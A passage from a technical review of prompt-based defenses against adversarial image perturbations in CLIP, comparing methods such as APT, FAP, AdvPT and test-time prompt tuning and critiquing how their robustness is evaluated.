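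AGFT's results don't fit well with the idea that a robust encoder should stay close to the original one. Its embeddings move further from the original than TeCoA's, yet it has 7 points more clean accuracy and is second only to TRAG in robustness. The softened target probably explains part of the movement. Because the temperature $\tau$ is fixed, the encoder can only become less confident by bringing its similarities to the different class texts closer together, which requires moving the embedding. FARE's theorem shows only that a small distance is enough to preserve similarities, and AGFT's results suggest that it isn't necessary for good classification.

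## What do prompt defenses train while the encoder stays frozen?

Where a prompt defense inserts its trained vectors determines what it can change. Text prompts change only the class vectors, so any given image keeps the same embedding, while visual prompts change only the image embeddings.

### APT: learned vectors before the class name

CLIP's text encoder starts by looking up a vector of 512 numbers, called a word embedding, for each word or word fragment. A template such as "a photo of a" is therefore a choice of four vectors to place before the class name. APT replaces them with $M$ vectors that training can set to any values, so they don't have to match real words. The input for class $k$ becomes

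$$t_k = [v_1][v_2]\cdots[v_M][c_k],$$

where $c_k$ is the fixed word embedding of the class name. In the shared version, all classes use the same $M$ vectors. In the class-specific version, each class has its own. Li and colleagues also tried putting the class name at the front or in the middle, which made almost no difference.

The idea of training the prompt came from a test of six fixed templates. Robust accuracy averaged over 11 datasets was 8.5% with four nonsense words before the class name and 10.6% with "this is a photo of a". Li and colleagues describe the model only as pre-trained CLIP, but these figures are close to the 10.3% they report for hand-written templates on a TeCoA encoder at 4/255. If changing the wording alone could shift robustness by two points, training it on attacked images might shift robustness further.

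One training step goes like this:

1. Put the current vectors before every class name and run the text encoder, which gives one text embedding per class.
2. Attack each image in the batch with PGD, raising the cross-entropy loss computed with these text embeddings.
3. Compute the same loss on the attacked images.
4. Pass the gradient back through the text encoder to the vectors $v$, and update only those.

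The next batch starts from the new vectors, so its attack is aimed at the new text embeddings.

The loss is the same cross-entropy as in TeCoA, but it now moves the other side of the comparison. With $r$ for the attacked image embedding and $s_k$ for the text embedding of class $k$, both scaled to length 1, the direction that lowers the loss fastest is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = \frac{1}{\tau}\big(\mathbb{1}[k = y] - p(k \mid z)\big)\, r,$$

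where $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The TeCoA loss moves the attacked image toward the correct text. APT moves the correct text toward the attacked image, and moves every other class text away in proportion to its current probability. A shared prompt cannot do this for each class separately, because any change to $v$ moves all the text embeddings at once. The update is a compromise between the directions that would suit each class.

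The trained vectors are hard to interpret. For a prompt trained on ImageNet, the nearest real words include "optimizing", "dent", "daisies" and "hashtags". Li and colleagues warn that the nearest word may not reflect what a vector does.

### Why the attack has to follow the prompt

The attacker in step 2 needs class texts to attack, and Li and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them:

- **Constant:** the attack always uses "a photo of a" before the class name. Neither the encoder nor the template changes, so each attacked image can be computed once and reused.
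- **On-the-fly:** the attack uses the current learned prompt, as in the steps above.
- **Perturbed:** the attack uses the current prompt and also shifts its word embeddings to raise the loss further, with step size $\alpha'$.

Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, averaged over 11 datasets. The 16 prompt vectors were trained with 16 shots at 4/255, using a ViT-B/32 TeCoA image encoder.

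| Attack used in training | Shared vectors | Class-specific vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 44.4 / 12.3 | 43.5 / 11.1 |
| On-the-fly | 51.1 / 20.2 | 54.2 / 20.7 |
| Perturbed, $\alpha' = 0.001$ | 51.6 / 20.3 | 54.2 / 20.7 |
| Perturbed, $\alpha' = 0.1$ | 53.3 / 18.0 | 55.1 / 19.4 |

Hand-written templates reach 10.3% robust accuracy on this encoder. Training against a constant attack improves on that by only 2 points, while training against the on-the-fly attack improves on it by nearly 10. Perturbing the prompt as well adds almost nothing at a small step size and lowers robustness at a large one. APT therefore uses the on-the-fly attack by default.

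The constant attack fails because images built to fool one prompt are much less effective against another. With a shared prompt trained on all the available data, robust accuracy was 24.8% when the attacker used the learned prompt and at least 35.3% when the attacker used any of the six fixed templates. As training moves the prompt away from the template, the stored attacks become weaker and the prompt learns less from them.

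Evaluating APT with attacks generated using the prompt "a photo of a" instead of its learned prompt would overstate its robustness by more than 10 points. Li and colleagues use the learned prompt to generate attacks in their main tests.

### Visual prompts made of pixels

Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, tested pixel prompts on an ordinary image classifier rather than on CLIP. They froze the classifier and trained one pattern $u$, added to every image, with

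$$\min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \lambda\, L(x + u, y) + \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x' + u, y) \Big],$$

with $\lambda = 1$. The first term keeps accuracy on clean images, and the second is adversarial training. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits only the attacker. The defender's pattern can be as strong as the range of pixel values allows.

A single pattern did poorly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 classes, it raised a normally trained ResNet18's robust accuracy from 0% to 16.7% under 100-step PGD at 8/255, but lowered its clean accuracy from 94.9% to 27.8%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the attacker tailoring a perturbation to each image while the defender uses the same pattern for all of them.

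Their own proposal is one pattern per class. At test time, the correct class is unknown, so the method adds each class's pattern to the image in turn, records the score for that class, and picks the class with the highest score. Trained separately, the patterns did even worse than a single one, because the pattern for "cat" tended to make any image look like a cat. Three extra penalties address this by training the patterns together:

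- The correct class, scored with its own pattern, must beat every other class scored with its own.
- A class's pattern must not push images of other classes toward that class.
- The correct class must score higher with its own pattern than with any other.

The second penalty helped most. With all three, clean accuracy reached 57.6% and robust accuracy 33.6% under the same 100-step attack.

Li and colleagues tried both kinds of pattern on CLIP. Class-specific patterns generalized poorly across their 11 datasets, so they used a single pattern as the baseline for APT. In the formula above, the attacker takes the pattern into account, but Li and colleagues generate the training perturbation without the pattern and add the pattern afterwards. Their own ablation shows that text prompts perform badly when training attacks are generated without taking them into account. The same may be true of pixel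 patterns, in which case this baseline understates how well they can work.

### Visual prompts made of tokens

Prompts can also enter the image encoder after the pixels. A ViT-B/32 turns each of an image's 49 patches into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. It adds a class token, whose final state becomes the image embedding. A token-level visual prompt inserts extra trained vectors into this sequence:

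$$\big[\,c_{\text{cls}},\; u_1, \dots, u_m,\; e_1(x), \dots, e_{49}(x)\,\big].$$

The tokens influence each other through attention, in which each token collects a weighted average of information from the whole sequence. Suppose that, without the prompt, one attention unit gives a token the average $a$. With the prompt inserted, the same unit gives

$$a' = (1 - \beta)\, a + \beta\, a_u,$$

where $a_u$ is the average over the prompt tokens alone and $\beta$ is the share of attention that goes to them. This follows directly from the way attention normalizes its weights to add up to 1. The share $\beta$ depends on the token, and so on the image. A trained prompt can therefore have a strong effect on some images and a weak one on others.

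Inserted tokens change the function the encoder computes, although its weights stay the same. These tokens don't have to correspond to anything a picture could contain. A pixel pattern $u$ is more restricted because it gives $\phi(x+u)$, the original function applied to a different picture. It can therefore only produce embeddings that the original encoder would have produced for some picture.

Deep prompting trains a separate set of prompt vectors for each of several layers. After each of these layers, the model replaces the outputs at the prompt positions with the next set. Depth seems to matter more than the number of prompt tokens. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, varied both on one dataset with 16 shots, starting from the standard encoder. Going from 2 to 10 layers raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 19.0% to 58.0%,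 while going from 2 to 12 tokens raised it from 56.9% to 61.8%.

### FAP: separating embeddings while matching predictions

Zhou and colleagues' method, FAP, trains prompts for both encoders, inserting two tokens into each of the first 9 layers of each encoder. It trains only the visual prompts directly and computes the text prompts from them with a trained linear projection $h$, as $P_t = h(P_v)$.

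Earlier prompt methods for CLIP projected text prompts into visual prompts. Zhou and colleagues found that this was sometimes unstable under adversarial training. The part of the loss that compares clean and attacked predictions dropped to zero early on, while the loss on clean images stayed high. If all class texts had the same embedding, for example, CLIP would give every class the same probability for any image, so its clean and attacked predictions would match but be useless. Deriving the text prompts from the visual ones instead leaves less freedom to reach such a solution.

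With $\phi_u$ for the image encoder including its prompts, $P(x)$ and $P(z)$ for the class probabilities on the clean and attacked image, and $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability of the correct class, the loss is

$$L_{\text{FAP}} = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda\, \big(1 + \cos(\phi_u(x), \phi_u(z))\big)\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(x)\,\|\,P(z)\big).$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the clean image, and the KL divergence serves the same purpose as the $\beta$ term in PMG-AFT. The unusual cosine factor is 2 when the clean and attacked embeddings point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 0 when they are opposite. Minimizing the product therefore favors prompts that push the two image embeddings apart, which is the opposite of FARE's training objective.

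The product of the cosine factor $C$ and the divergence $D$ has gradient $C\,\nabla D + D\,\nabla C$, so the push to separate the embeddings is proportional to $D$. The push is strong for images whose predictions the attack has changed and disappears where the predictions already agree.

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the cosine factor. First, they argue that forcing the image encoder to produce the same output for clean and attacked images sacrifices generalization, and that the two only need to agree when compared with text. Second, without the factor, some attacked embeddings end up very close to clean ones. They interpret this as training having reduced the loss by making the attacks weak, and the prompts would learn little from weak attacks. Their direct evidence is a plot of embeddings from one class of Caltech101, in which the factor clearly separates the clean and attacked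 embeddings.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. The table shows results from their 16-shot base-to-new test, which starts from the standard encoder. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 1/255.

| Adversarial part of the loss | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence only | 71.2 / 37.7 | 49.5 / 21.2 |
| KL with cosine separation (FAP) | 70.6 / 39.2 | 51.8 / 23.7 |
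| KL with squared-error separation | 77.7 / 20.3 | 64.7 / 15.9 |

The cosine factor raises robust accuracy by about 1.5 points on base classes and 2.5 on new ones. In the paper's main results, FAP's robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.2 points on base classes and 2.6 on new ones, so these gains could come from chance. Using squared error to separate the embeddings lowers robustness a lot, so pushing them apart doesn't help in itself.

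Zhou and colleagues also tested the projection and the loss separately, starting from a method with text-to-image projection and the TeCoA loss. Reversing the projection alone lowered base-class robustness from 30.7% to 30.1%. Changing the loss alone raised it to 35.3%, and changing both raised it to 39.2%. This fits their explanation that reversing the projection fixes an instability that appears when the loss has separate clean and adversarial parts.

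### CAPT, ER-APT and ADAPT

CAPT adds a second model to imitate. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, train separate prompts for the two encoders and start from a TeCoA encoder, as APT does. Their concern is overfitting, so they ask the attacked image's predictions to match two targets: the prompted model's own predictions on the clean image, and those of a frozen CLIP without the trained prompts, $P_{\text{frz}}$:

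$$L_{\text{CAPT}} = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \Big[(1-\alpha)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(z)\,\|\,P(x)\big) + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(z)\,\|\,P_{\text{frz}}(x)\big)\Big].$$

The frozen model receives the clean image here, whereas PMG-AFT gives its original model the attacked image. In a 16-shot test on StanfordCars, adding the loss term that uses the frozen model raised both clean and robust accuracy by about 2 points.

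The frozen model's weight, $\alpha$, changes from image to image. Yang and colleagues say that it reflects how reliable each model is on the clean image, but their formula gives more weight to the less reliable model. It simplifies to $\alpha = p/(p + p_{\text{frz}})$, where $p$ and $p_{\text{frz}}$ are the probabilities that the prompted and frozen models give the correct class. If the prompted model gives 0.8 and the frozen one 0.2, the frozen model gets 80% of the weight. Either the printed formula has a mistake, or CAPT does weight the models this way.

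ER-APT changes the training attack. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models*, argue that PGD follows a single gradient path and may stop short of the worst perturbation nearby. They keep a population of perturbations for each image and repeat four operations:

1. Move every perturbation one PGD step.
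2. Keep the third with the highest loss.
3. Make a second third by adding small random noise to the survivors.
4. Make the last third by blending random pairs of survivors.

ER-APT then trains the prompts on the adversarial examples left after the last round, so each update uses several attacked versions of an image. During training, it also gives less weight to whichever of the clean and adversarial losses is falling faster.

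ADAPT, from 2026, adds disentangled prompts, whose purpose is to keep different kinds of information in separate prompt vectors.

### How many numbers does training change?

A text prompt of 16 vectors with 512 dimensions each has $16 \times 512 = 8{,}192$ trainable parameters if all classes share it. If each class has its own 16 vectors, the total is $100 \times 8{,}192 = 819{,}200$ for 100 classes and more than 8 million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Fine-tuning the whole ViT-B/32 image encoder changes about 88 million parameters.

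| Design | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|
| 1 shared text vector | 512 |
| 16 shared text vectors | 8,192 |
| 16 text vectors for each of 100 classes | 819,200 |
| 200 visual tokens and a 40-pixel frame | 241,920 |
| FAP, with prompts in 9 layers | about 420,000 |

Mao and colleagues trained the 200-token design, their large visual prompt, on all of ImageNet. Its tokens contain $200 \times 768 = 153{,}600$ trained parameters, and its frame contains the other 88,320.

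Most of FAP's trained parameters are in the projection. A single matrix from 768 to 512 dimensions has 393,216 parameters, while two visual tokens in each of 9 layers have 13,824 in total. The text prompts are fixed once training ends, so a user could store them and discard the projection.

Adding trainable parameters to the prompt helps only up to a point. Li and colleagues tested prompts of different lengths on the TeCoA encoder, with 16 shots at 4/255. Going from 1 to 16 shared vectors raised robust accuracy from 16.8% to 20.2%, while class-specific prompts stayed at about 20.7% whatever their length. With 100 classes, even one vector per class adds up to 51,200 parameters, over six times as many as the longest shared prompt, so capacity was probably no longer what limited robustness.

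Li and colleagues also wanted their pixel pattern to have as many trainable numbers as the shared text prompt, and gave it a "prompt size" of 52. A 52-by-52 square of color pixels has 8,112 numbers, close to the text prompt's 8,192. But they describe the pattern as padding around the image, and a frame 52 pixels wide would have 107,328 numbers.

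## Can prompts make a standard CLIP encoder robust?

Prompts can make a standard encoder partly robust if they act inside the image encoder, but fine-tuning its weights seems to work better. Text prompts alone probably don't work. Some results suggest otherwise, but they may hold only against an attacker who doesn't know the prompt.

### Text prompts alone

APT's main experiments use an image encoder that is already robust. Li and colleagues also tried APT on encoders without robust training, where it either did no better than hand-written templates or collapsed during training. Pixel patterns and linear heads did not help such encoders much either. They give no accuracies or perturbation budget for these runs, so it's unclear how badly the methods failed. Li and colleagues conclude that APT needs a robust image encoder.

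They think this is likely because these methods train so few parameters compared with the size of the encoders. I doubt the number of parameters is the main problem. FAP makes a standard encoder partly robust by training about 420,000 parameters, fewer than the 512,000 weights a linear head for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have. Where the parameters act probably matters more. A text prompt or a linear head leaves every image embedding unchanged, so if an attack can move the embedding far enough, changing the class vectors won't help much.

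### AdvPT and attacks made in advance

AdvPT uses text prompts to defend CLIP without retraining its encoders. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, describe its training in two stages:

1. Attack every training image to push its embedding away from the clean one, and store the results. This stage uses only the image encoder.
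2. Train the text prompt to match the stored embeddings to the correct classes.

The attack therefore runs before there is a trained prompt to attack. If $A(x)$ is the stored attacked version of image $x$, the training problem is

$$\min_{v} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, L\big(v, A(x), y\big).$$

Unlike adversarial training, this method has no inner maximization. It is ordinary training on a fixed set of altered images, so training can adapt the prompt $v$ to where this particular attack tends to move embeddings. An attacker who knows $v$ can move them somewhere else. APT's "constant" attack has a similar weakness.

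Zhou, Bai and colleagues (not the team behind FAP) compared AdvPT with other defenses on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They trained and tested each defense on the same dataset. The table shows robust accuracy under 100-step PGD at 1/255.

| Defense | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard CLIP) | 9.3 | 4.6 |
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 63.9 | 6.5 |
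| AdvPT | 66.7 | 44.2 |
| Visual prompt | 74.5 | 45.4 |
| Fine-tuning with the TeCoA loss | 85.1 | 60.7 |
| MMCoA | 84.6 | 59.5 |

MMCoA, their own method, fine-tunes both encoders. It trains with the TeCoA loss and a second loss that matches clean images to class texts in which an attack has replaced a word.

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on clean images alone comes within 3 points of AdvPT, so AdvPT's result there is less impressive than it looks. On CIFAR-100, AdvPT gains almost 40 points, while clean fine-tuning barely helps.

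The gain is hard to interpret without knowing which prompt the attacker used. Zhou, Bai and colleagues describe their attacks as white-box by default, meaning the attacker has full access to the model. But they define the image attack using the text embeddings of "This is a photo of a" plus the class name, and they don't say whether they replaced this template with AdvPT's learned prompt when they tested AdvPT. If they didn't, the test overstates AdvPT's robustness. That could also explain why AdvPT appears to succeed on a standard encoder where APT fails, since Li and colleagues attack APT through its learned prompt.

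### Visual prompts and fine-tuning from the same start

In the same comparison, the visual prompt is 10.5 points less robust than fine-tuning with the TeCoA loss on CIFAR-10 and 15.4 points less robust on CIFAR-100. However, this gap depends heavily on training settings. To test the parts of MMCoA separately, Zhou, Bai and colleagues also trained with only the loss that matches attacked images to clean class texts. By their own formulas this is the TeCoA loss, yet the results are much worse:

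| Robust accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA loss, as a baseline | 85.1 | 60.7 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| The same loss, as part of MMCoA | 76.7 | 47.3 | 22.1 | 32.6 |

The baseline's learning rate and training length were tuned, which may explain the difference. The visual prompt is only about 2 points behind the weaker version on both CIFAR datasets. Fine-tuning still does better, but its lead may depend on how carefully each method was tuned.

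Zhou, Bai and colleagues also compared fine-tuning both encoders with fine-tuning only the image encoder. Training both gave more robustness, and they conclude that robustness grows with the number of trained parameters. But the attack in this test changed the class text as well as the image. Training the text encoder should help against altered text, so the result doesn't show that it helps when the attacker can change only the image.

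#### The role of text in the loss

Mao and colleagues compared visual prompts with fine-tuning under several losses. Fine-tuning worked better with losses that used text, while visual prompts worked better with losses that did not.

One alternative that didn't use text added a linear layer to the image encoder and trained against ordinary class labels. Another matched the embeddings of attacked images to those of clean ones. CLIP needs image embeddings to be close to the right class texts for classification, and a loss that ignores text does nothing to keep them close. Fine-tuning can change the encoder in many more ways than a prompt can, so it may move image embeddings further from the right texts.

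FARE shows that fine-tuning can work well without text, because it trains toward the original CLIP embeddings, which already match the text encoder. The earlier advantage of visual prompts therefore seems to have come from the particular losses compared.

#### Training on a small dataset

Wang and colleagues compare the two approaches directly in the supplement to their PMG-AFT paper. Starting from the standard encoder, they trained either the weights or a visual prompt on CIFAR-100, using both the TeCoA loss and the PMG-AFT loss. They tested on 16 datasets with 10-step PGD at 1/255.

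With the PMG-AFT loss, average robust accuracy was 26.1% for fine-tuning and 18.7% for the prompt. With the TeCoA loss, the averages were 21.4% and 15.8%. Including CIFAR-100 in these averages hides an important difference, so the table below separates it from the other 15 datasets, with averages calculated from the published results. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Loss | What was trained | CIFAR-100 | Other 15 datasets |
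|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing (standard encoder) | 63.5 / 19.5 | 59.8 / 17.6 |
| TeCoA | Weights | 69.5 / 39.3 | 55.1 / 20.2 |
| TeCoA | Visual prompt | 57.0 / 37.9 | 33.9 / 14.3 |
| PMG-AFT | Weights | 60.2 / 36.3 | 56.5 / 25.4 |
| PMG-AFT | Visual prompt | 61.1 / 41.0 | 41.2 / 17.2 |

On CIFAR-100, the prompts work well. With the PMG-AFT loss, the prompt is 4.7 points more robust than the fine-tuned weights. On the other datasets, neither prompt is more robust than the undefended encoder, and both greatly reduce clean accuracy. On Food101, for example, the undefended encoder classifies 76.8% of clean images correctly. With the TeCoA loss, fine-tuning lowers this to 69.6% and the prompt lowers it to 24.8%.

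Prompt tuning trains fewer parameters than fine-tuning but harms performance more outside its training data. One possible reason is that even a prompt with few parameters can substantially change the model's behavior. The encoder processes every image together with the same prompt, whose values can become large. Fine-tuning with a low learning rate changes many weights, but each may stay close to its original value.

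This test used the same weak attack as Wang and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet tests, so the robust accuracies are less reliable than the clean ones. The undefended encoder kept 45.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.3% in Zhou, Bai and colleagues' test at the same perturbation budget. A stronger attack could change the gaps in robust accuracy between methods, but it wouldn't affect the loss of clean accuracy.

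#### Training on ImageNet

Visual prompts do much better with ImageNet as the training set. In Zhou, Lin and colleagues' FAP paper, a large visual prompt trained on all of ImageNet averages 46.6% clean accuracy and 25.2% robust accuracy over ten other datasets. Li and colleagues tested a TeCoA encoder, also trained on all of ImageNet, with hand-written templates. It averages 45.2% clean and 32.1% robust accuracy over the same ten datasets plus ImageNet. Both results are for a ViT-B/32, with robust accuracy measured under 100-step PGD at 1/255.

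Clean accuracy is therefore about the same, and robust accuracy is about 7 points higher with fine-tuning. Including ImageNet in the second average accounts for little of this gap, since it is only one of 11 datasets. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack, which is about 54% for the prompt and 71% for the fine-tuned encoder.

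Differences in training and attack details could explain part of the gap. Still, this comparison is more informative than the one on CIFAR-100, because both approaches usually use ImageNet for training and neither has lost most of its general accuracy.

### FAP: a few labeled images per class

FAP is the clearest case of prompts making a standard encoder more robust with little data. Zhou, Lin and colleagues compared it with three other prompt methods, all starting from the standard ViT-B/32:

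- **AdvVP** trains a visual prompt and keeps hand-written class texts.
- **AdvVLP** trains prompts for both encoders.
- **AdvMaPLe** also trains prompts for both, but computes the visual prompts from the text prompts.

In one test, each method was trained on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labeled images per class from each of 11 datasets. The methods with learned text prompts improved with more images, but AdvVP did not. FAP had the highest average clean and robust accuracy.

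They give exact averages for a related test, in which each method trains on 16 images per class from half of a dataset's classes. The table shows results on new images of those classes, under 100-step PGD at 1/255. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, and the last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Method | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Share surviving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
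| AdvVP | 31.7 ± 6.6 | 14.4 ± 2.3 | 46 |
| AdvVLP | 59.0 ± 11.7 | 32.4 ± 6.7 | 55 |
| AdvMaPLe | 60.4 ± 8.0 | 30.7 ± 4.7 | 51 |
| FAP | 70.5 ± 0.8 | 38.1 ± 2.2 | 54 |

FAP's robust accuracy is 5.7 points higher than AdvVLP's, and its clean accuracy is 11.6 points higher. The share of correct answers that stay correct under attack is almost identical for the two methods, so FAP's robustness advantage seems to come from classifying more clean images correctly. Its results also vary much less between runs, which is useful because prompt training on a standard encoder can easily fail.

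AdvVP's poor result fits with Li and colleagues' finding that pixel patterns don't help a standard encoder much. Learned text prompts fail alone but seem to be useful alongside visual prompts. The visual prompts can change how the encoder responds to an attack, and the text prompts can then adjust the class vectors to suit the new image embeddings. Zhou, Lin and colleagues give a different reason, that hand-written text contains no information about the attack. Both explanations are compatible with the results.

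Giving more weight to the adversarial part of FAP's loss improves robustness up to a point. Raising the weight $\lambda$ from 1 to 2.5 increases robust accuracy on the training classes from 36.3% to 41.4% and lowers clean accuracy from 72.0% to 68.4%. Raising it further to 3.5 lowers both, to 39.0% and 66.5%. Changing $\lambda$ alone doesn't seem to get FAP much past 41% robust accuracy.

The fine-tuned TeCoA encoder in Li and colleagues' tests has 32.1% robust accuracy on the same 11 datasets, although it was trained without labeled images from ten of them. FAP's 38.1% is higher, but FAP was trained on labeled images from every dataset and chooses among only half as many classes. The main experiments compare FAP only with other prompt methods. A fairer test would be to fine-tune the encoder's weights on the same 16 images per class.

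### What the attacker knows

All of these results depend on whether the attacker targets the defended model or the original one. An adaptive attack accounts for the whole defense, including any learned prompts. Li and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks later broke many defenses that had looked strong against other attacks.

Their own check on APT shows how much difference this can make. They trained the prompts on all the available data, using a TeCoA encoder at 4/255, and tested them against several attacks. The first row gives clean accuracy and the others give robust accuracy, averaged over 11 datasets.

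| Attack | Hand-written prompt (%) | APT, shared vectors (%) | APT, class-specific vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 54.9 | 59.4 |
| PGD using one of six other prompts | not tested | 35.3 to 37.9 | 42.0 to 44.2 |
| PGD using the defender's prompt | 10.3 | 24.8 | 27.0 |
| AutoAttack | 8.6 | 19.7 | 22.5 |

The two PGD rows differ only in the attacker's prompt, and the gap between them is even larger for class-specific vectors than for shared ones. With shared vectors, APT improves on the hand-written prompt by 14.5 points against an attacker who knows the prompt, but the improvement would appear to be about 25 points or more if the attack were run with the wrong prompt.

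The attacker's choice of prompt matters much less when the defender uses an ordinary template. Li and colleagues tested four natural templates, such as "a photo of a" and "an image of a", and found that robust accuracy changed by less than a point when the attacker used a different template from the defender. A learned prompt can produce class vectors that differ much more from those of any template.

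The check also helps rule out gradient masking, where a defense seems robust only because it gives PGD useless gradients. One sign of masking is that attacks computed on a different model work better than attacks computed directly on the defended one. For APT, the direct attack works best. AutoAttack lowers APT's robust accuracy by about a fifth compared with PGD, but it has a similar effect on the hand-written prompt, so APT's advantage doesn't seem to come from masking.

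A defender could make the attack harder by keeping the prompt secret, as the table shows. But an attacker with similar training images could train their own prompt, which might be a much better substitute for the secret one than a hand-written template. The check used six prompts that were all fixed in advance, so it doesn't measure this risk.

### Prompts tuned for each test image

Some defenses train a new prompt for every image they classify. TAPT (test-time adversarial prompt tuning) and R-TPT (robust test-time prompt tuning) both do this without changing the encoder's weights. They build on a method for improving CLIP's accuracy on unfamiliar images, which works roughly like this:

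1. Make several altered copies of the test image, for example by cropping it at random.
2. Compute CLIP's class probabilities for each copy and average them.
3. Adjust the prompt to make the average prediction more confident.
4. Classify the image with the adjusted prompt, then reset the prompt for the next image.

No label is necessary, because step 3 only reduces the entropy $H$ of the prediction. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. If $v_0$ is the starting prompt, $\bar p_v(x)$ the average prediction with prompt $v$, and $\eta$ the step size, one adjustment gives

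$$v^*(x) = v_0 - \eta\, \nabla_v H\big(\bar p_v(x)\big)\Big|_{v = v_0}.$$

TAPT adjusts prompts for both encoders and uses precomputed statistics of image embeddings. R-TPT reduces the entropy of each augmented copy of the image separately and gives more weight to copies that seem reliable.

Random crops can help because an attack on the full image may not work as well on part of it. Suppose CLIP assigns a probability of only 5% to "beagle" for an attacked picture of a beagle, but 80% for each of three random crops. The average over the full image and the crops is about 61%, and tuning the prompt then makes CLIP more confident in the correct answer.

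The same procedure can make things worse if the attacker designs the perturbation to survive cropping. If the three crops get 30% each, the average is about 24%, and with "foxhound" as the only other class, tuning now makes CLIP more confident in the wrong answer.

A test of such a defense therefore has to account for both the random crops and the tuning. The prompt depends on the image, so changing a pixel affects the loss in two ways:

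$$\frac{d}{dx} L\big(x, v^*(x)\big) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} + \left(\frac{\partial v^*}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}.$$

The first term is the direct effect with the prompt held fixed. The second is the effect of the pixel on the prompt. An attacker who uses only the original CLIP computes neither term correctly, because that attack uses $v_0$ instead of $v^*(x)$. These attackers know increasingly more about the defense:

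- **Original model only.** The attacker runs PGD on CLIP with a hand-written template and submits the result to the defended system.
- **Current prompt.** At each PGD step, the attacker tunes the prompt for the current image, then holds it fixed while computing the gradient.
- **Whole procedure.** The attacker also computes how the image changes the prompt, and averages the gradient over many random crops.

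The last two need much more computation than ordinary PGD, because an attack with 100 steps has to tune the prompt at least 100 times for each image. Researchers may prefer the first option for this reason, but it only measures whether an attack on one system transfers to another. They can also test the complete defense with AutoAttack's Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients through the tuning step, although random crops make the attack harder.

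A test-time method's high robust accuracy is therefore not directly comparable with a fine-tuned encoder's. Ordinary PGD targets a fine-tuned encoder's complete defense, because that defense is in the weights, but against a test-time method it may leave out the part that provides the protection. The resulting overestimate of robustness could be even larger for a prompt that changes with every image than it was for APT's fixed prompt.

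Another useful baseline for these methods would be averaging predictions over the same crops without tuning anything. Changing only the text prompt leaves the crops' image embeddings the same, so some or most of the robustness may come from the crops.

The same questions apply to test-time defenses that don't use prompts. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) proposes a "counterattack", which changes the test image again to undo the effect of the attack. On 16 datasets, it consistently improved on earlier test-time defenses adapted to CLIP, with little loss of clean accuracy. It also made adversarially fine-tuned encoders more robust. However, an attacker who knows about the counterattack can plan for it too.

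## How much do prompts add to an encoder that is already robust?

On a robust encoder, a text prompt trained on labeled images from the test dataset can more than double robust accuracy. Part of that gain comes from ordinary learning about the dataset. The papers reporting these results don't compare prompt training with fine-tuning the encoder's weights on the same images, so it is also unclear how much of the gain fine-tuning would have given.

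### APT on a TeCoA encoder

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues freeze a ViT-B/32 TeCoA encoder, then train and test on each of 11 datasets separately. "All" means the full training set, except on ImageNet, where it means 100 images per class. Every method trains on the same images. The table shows average results at 4/255, with clean accuracy first and robust accuracy under 100-step PGD second. For comparison, hand-written prompts score 33.0% clean and 10.3% robust on this encoder.

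| Shots | Pixel pattern | Linear head | APT, shared vectors | APT, class-specific vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.2 / 10.5 | 19.2 / 8.5 | 33.1 / 11.4 | 28.1 / 8.1 |
| 4 | 32.4 / 10.8 | 32.4 / 13.9 | 41.8 / 15.2 | 41.9 / 14.4 |
| 16 | 32.7 / 11.3 | 51.5 / 22.9 | 51.1 / 20.2 | 54.2 / 20.7 |
| All | 34.4 / 13.1 | 54.9 / 27.5 | 54.9 / 24.8 | 59.4 / 27.0 |

When trained on all the data, class-specific prompts gain 26.4 points of clean accuracy and 16.7 points of robust accuracy over hand-written ones. The linear head is half a point more robust than class-specific prompts but 4.5 points less accurate on clean images. The pixel pattern adds less than 3 points of robust accuracy, even with all the data.

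With one image per class, the order is very different. The shared prompt is the most robust, but it beats the hand-written prompts by only 1.1 points. Class-specific prompts and the linear head are worse than hand-written prompts on both measures. With four images per class, both are more robust than the hand-written prompts but still less robust than the shared prompt.

Li and colleagues attribute the poor results of class-specific prompts at low shots to overfitting. With 100 classes and one training image per class, a shared prompt of 16 vectors fits 8,192 numbers to 100 images. A class-specific prompt fits 8,192 numbers for each class, and only one training image shows that class. The vectors can adapt to accidental features of that image, such as its background. The dataset also matters. At every number of shots, class-specific prompts do better than shared ones on Flowers102 and worse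 on ImageNet.

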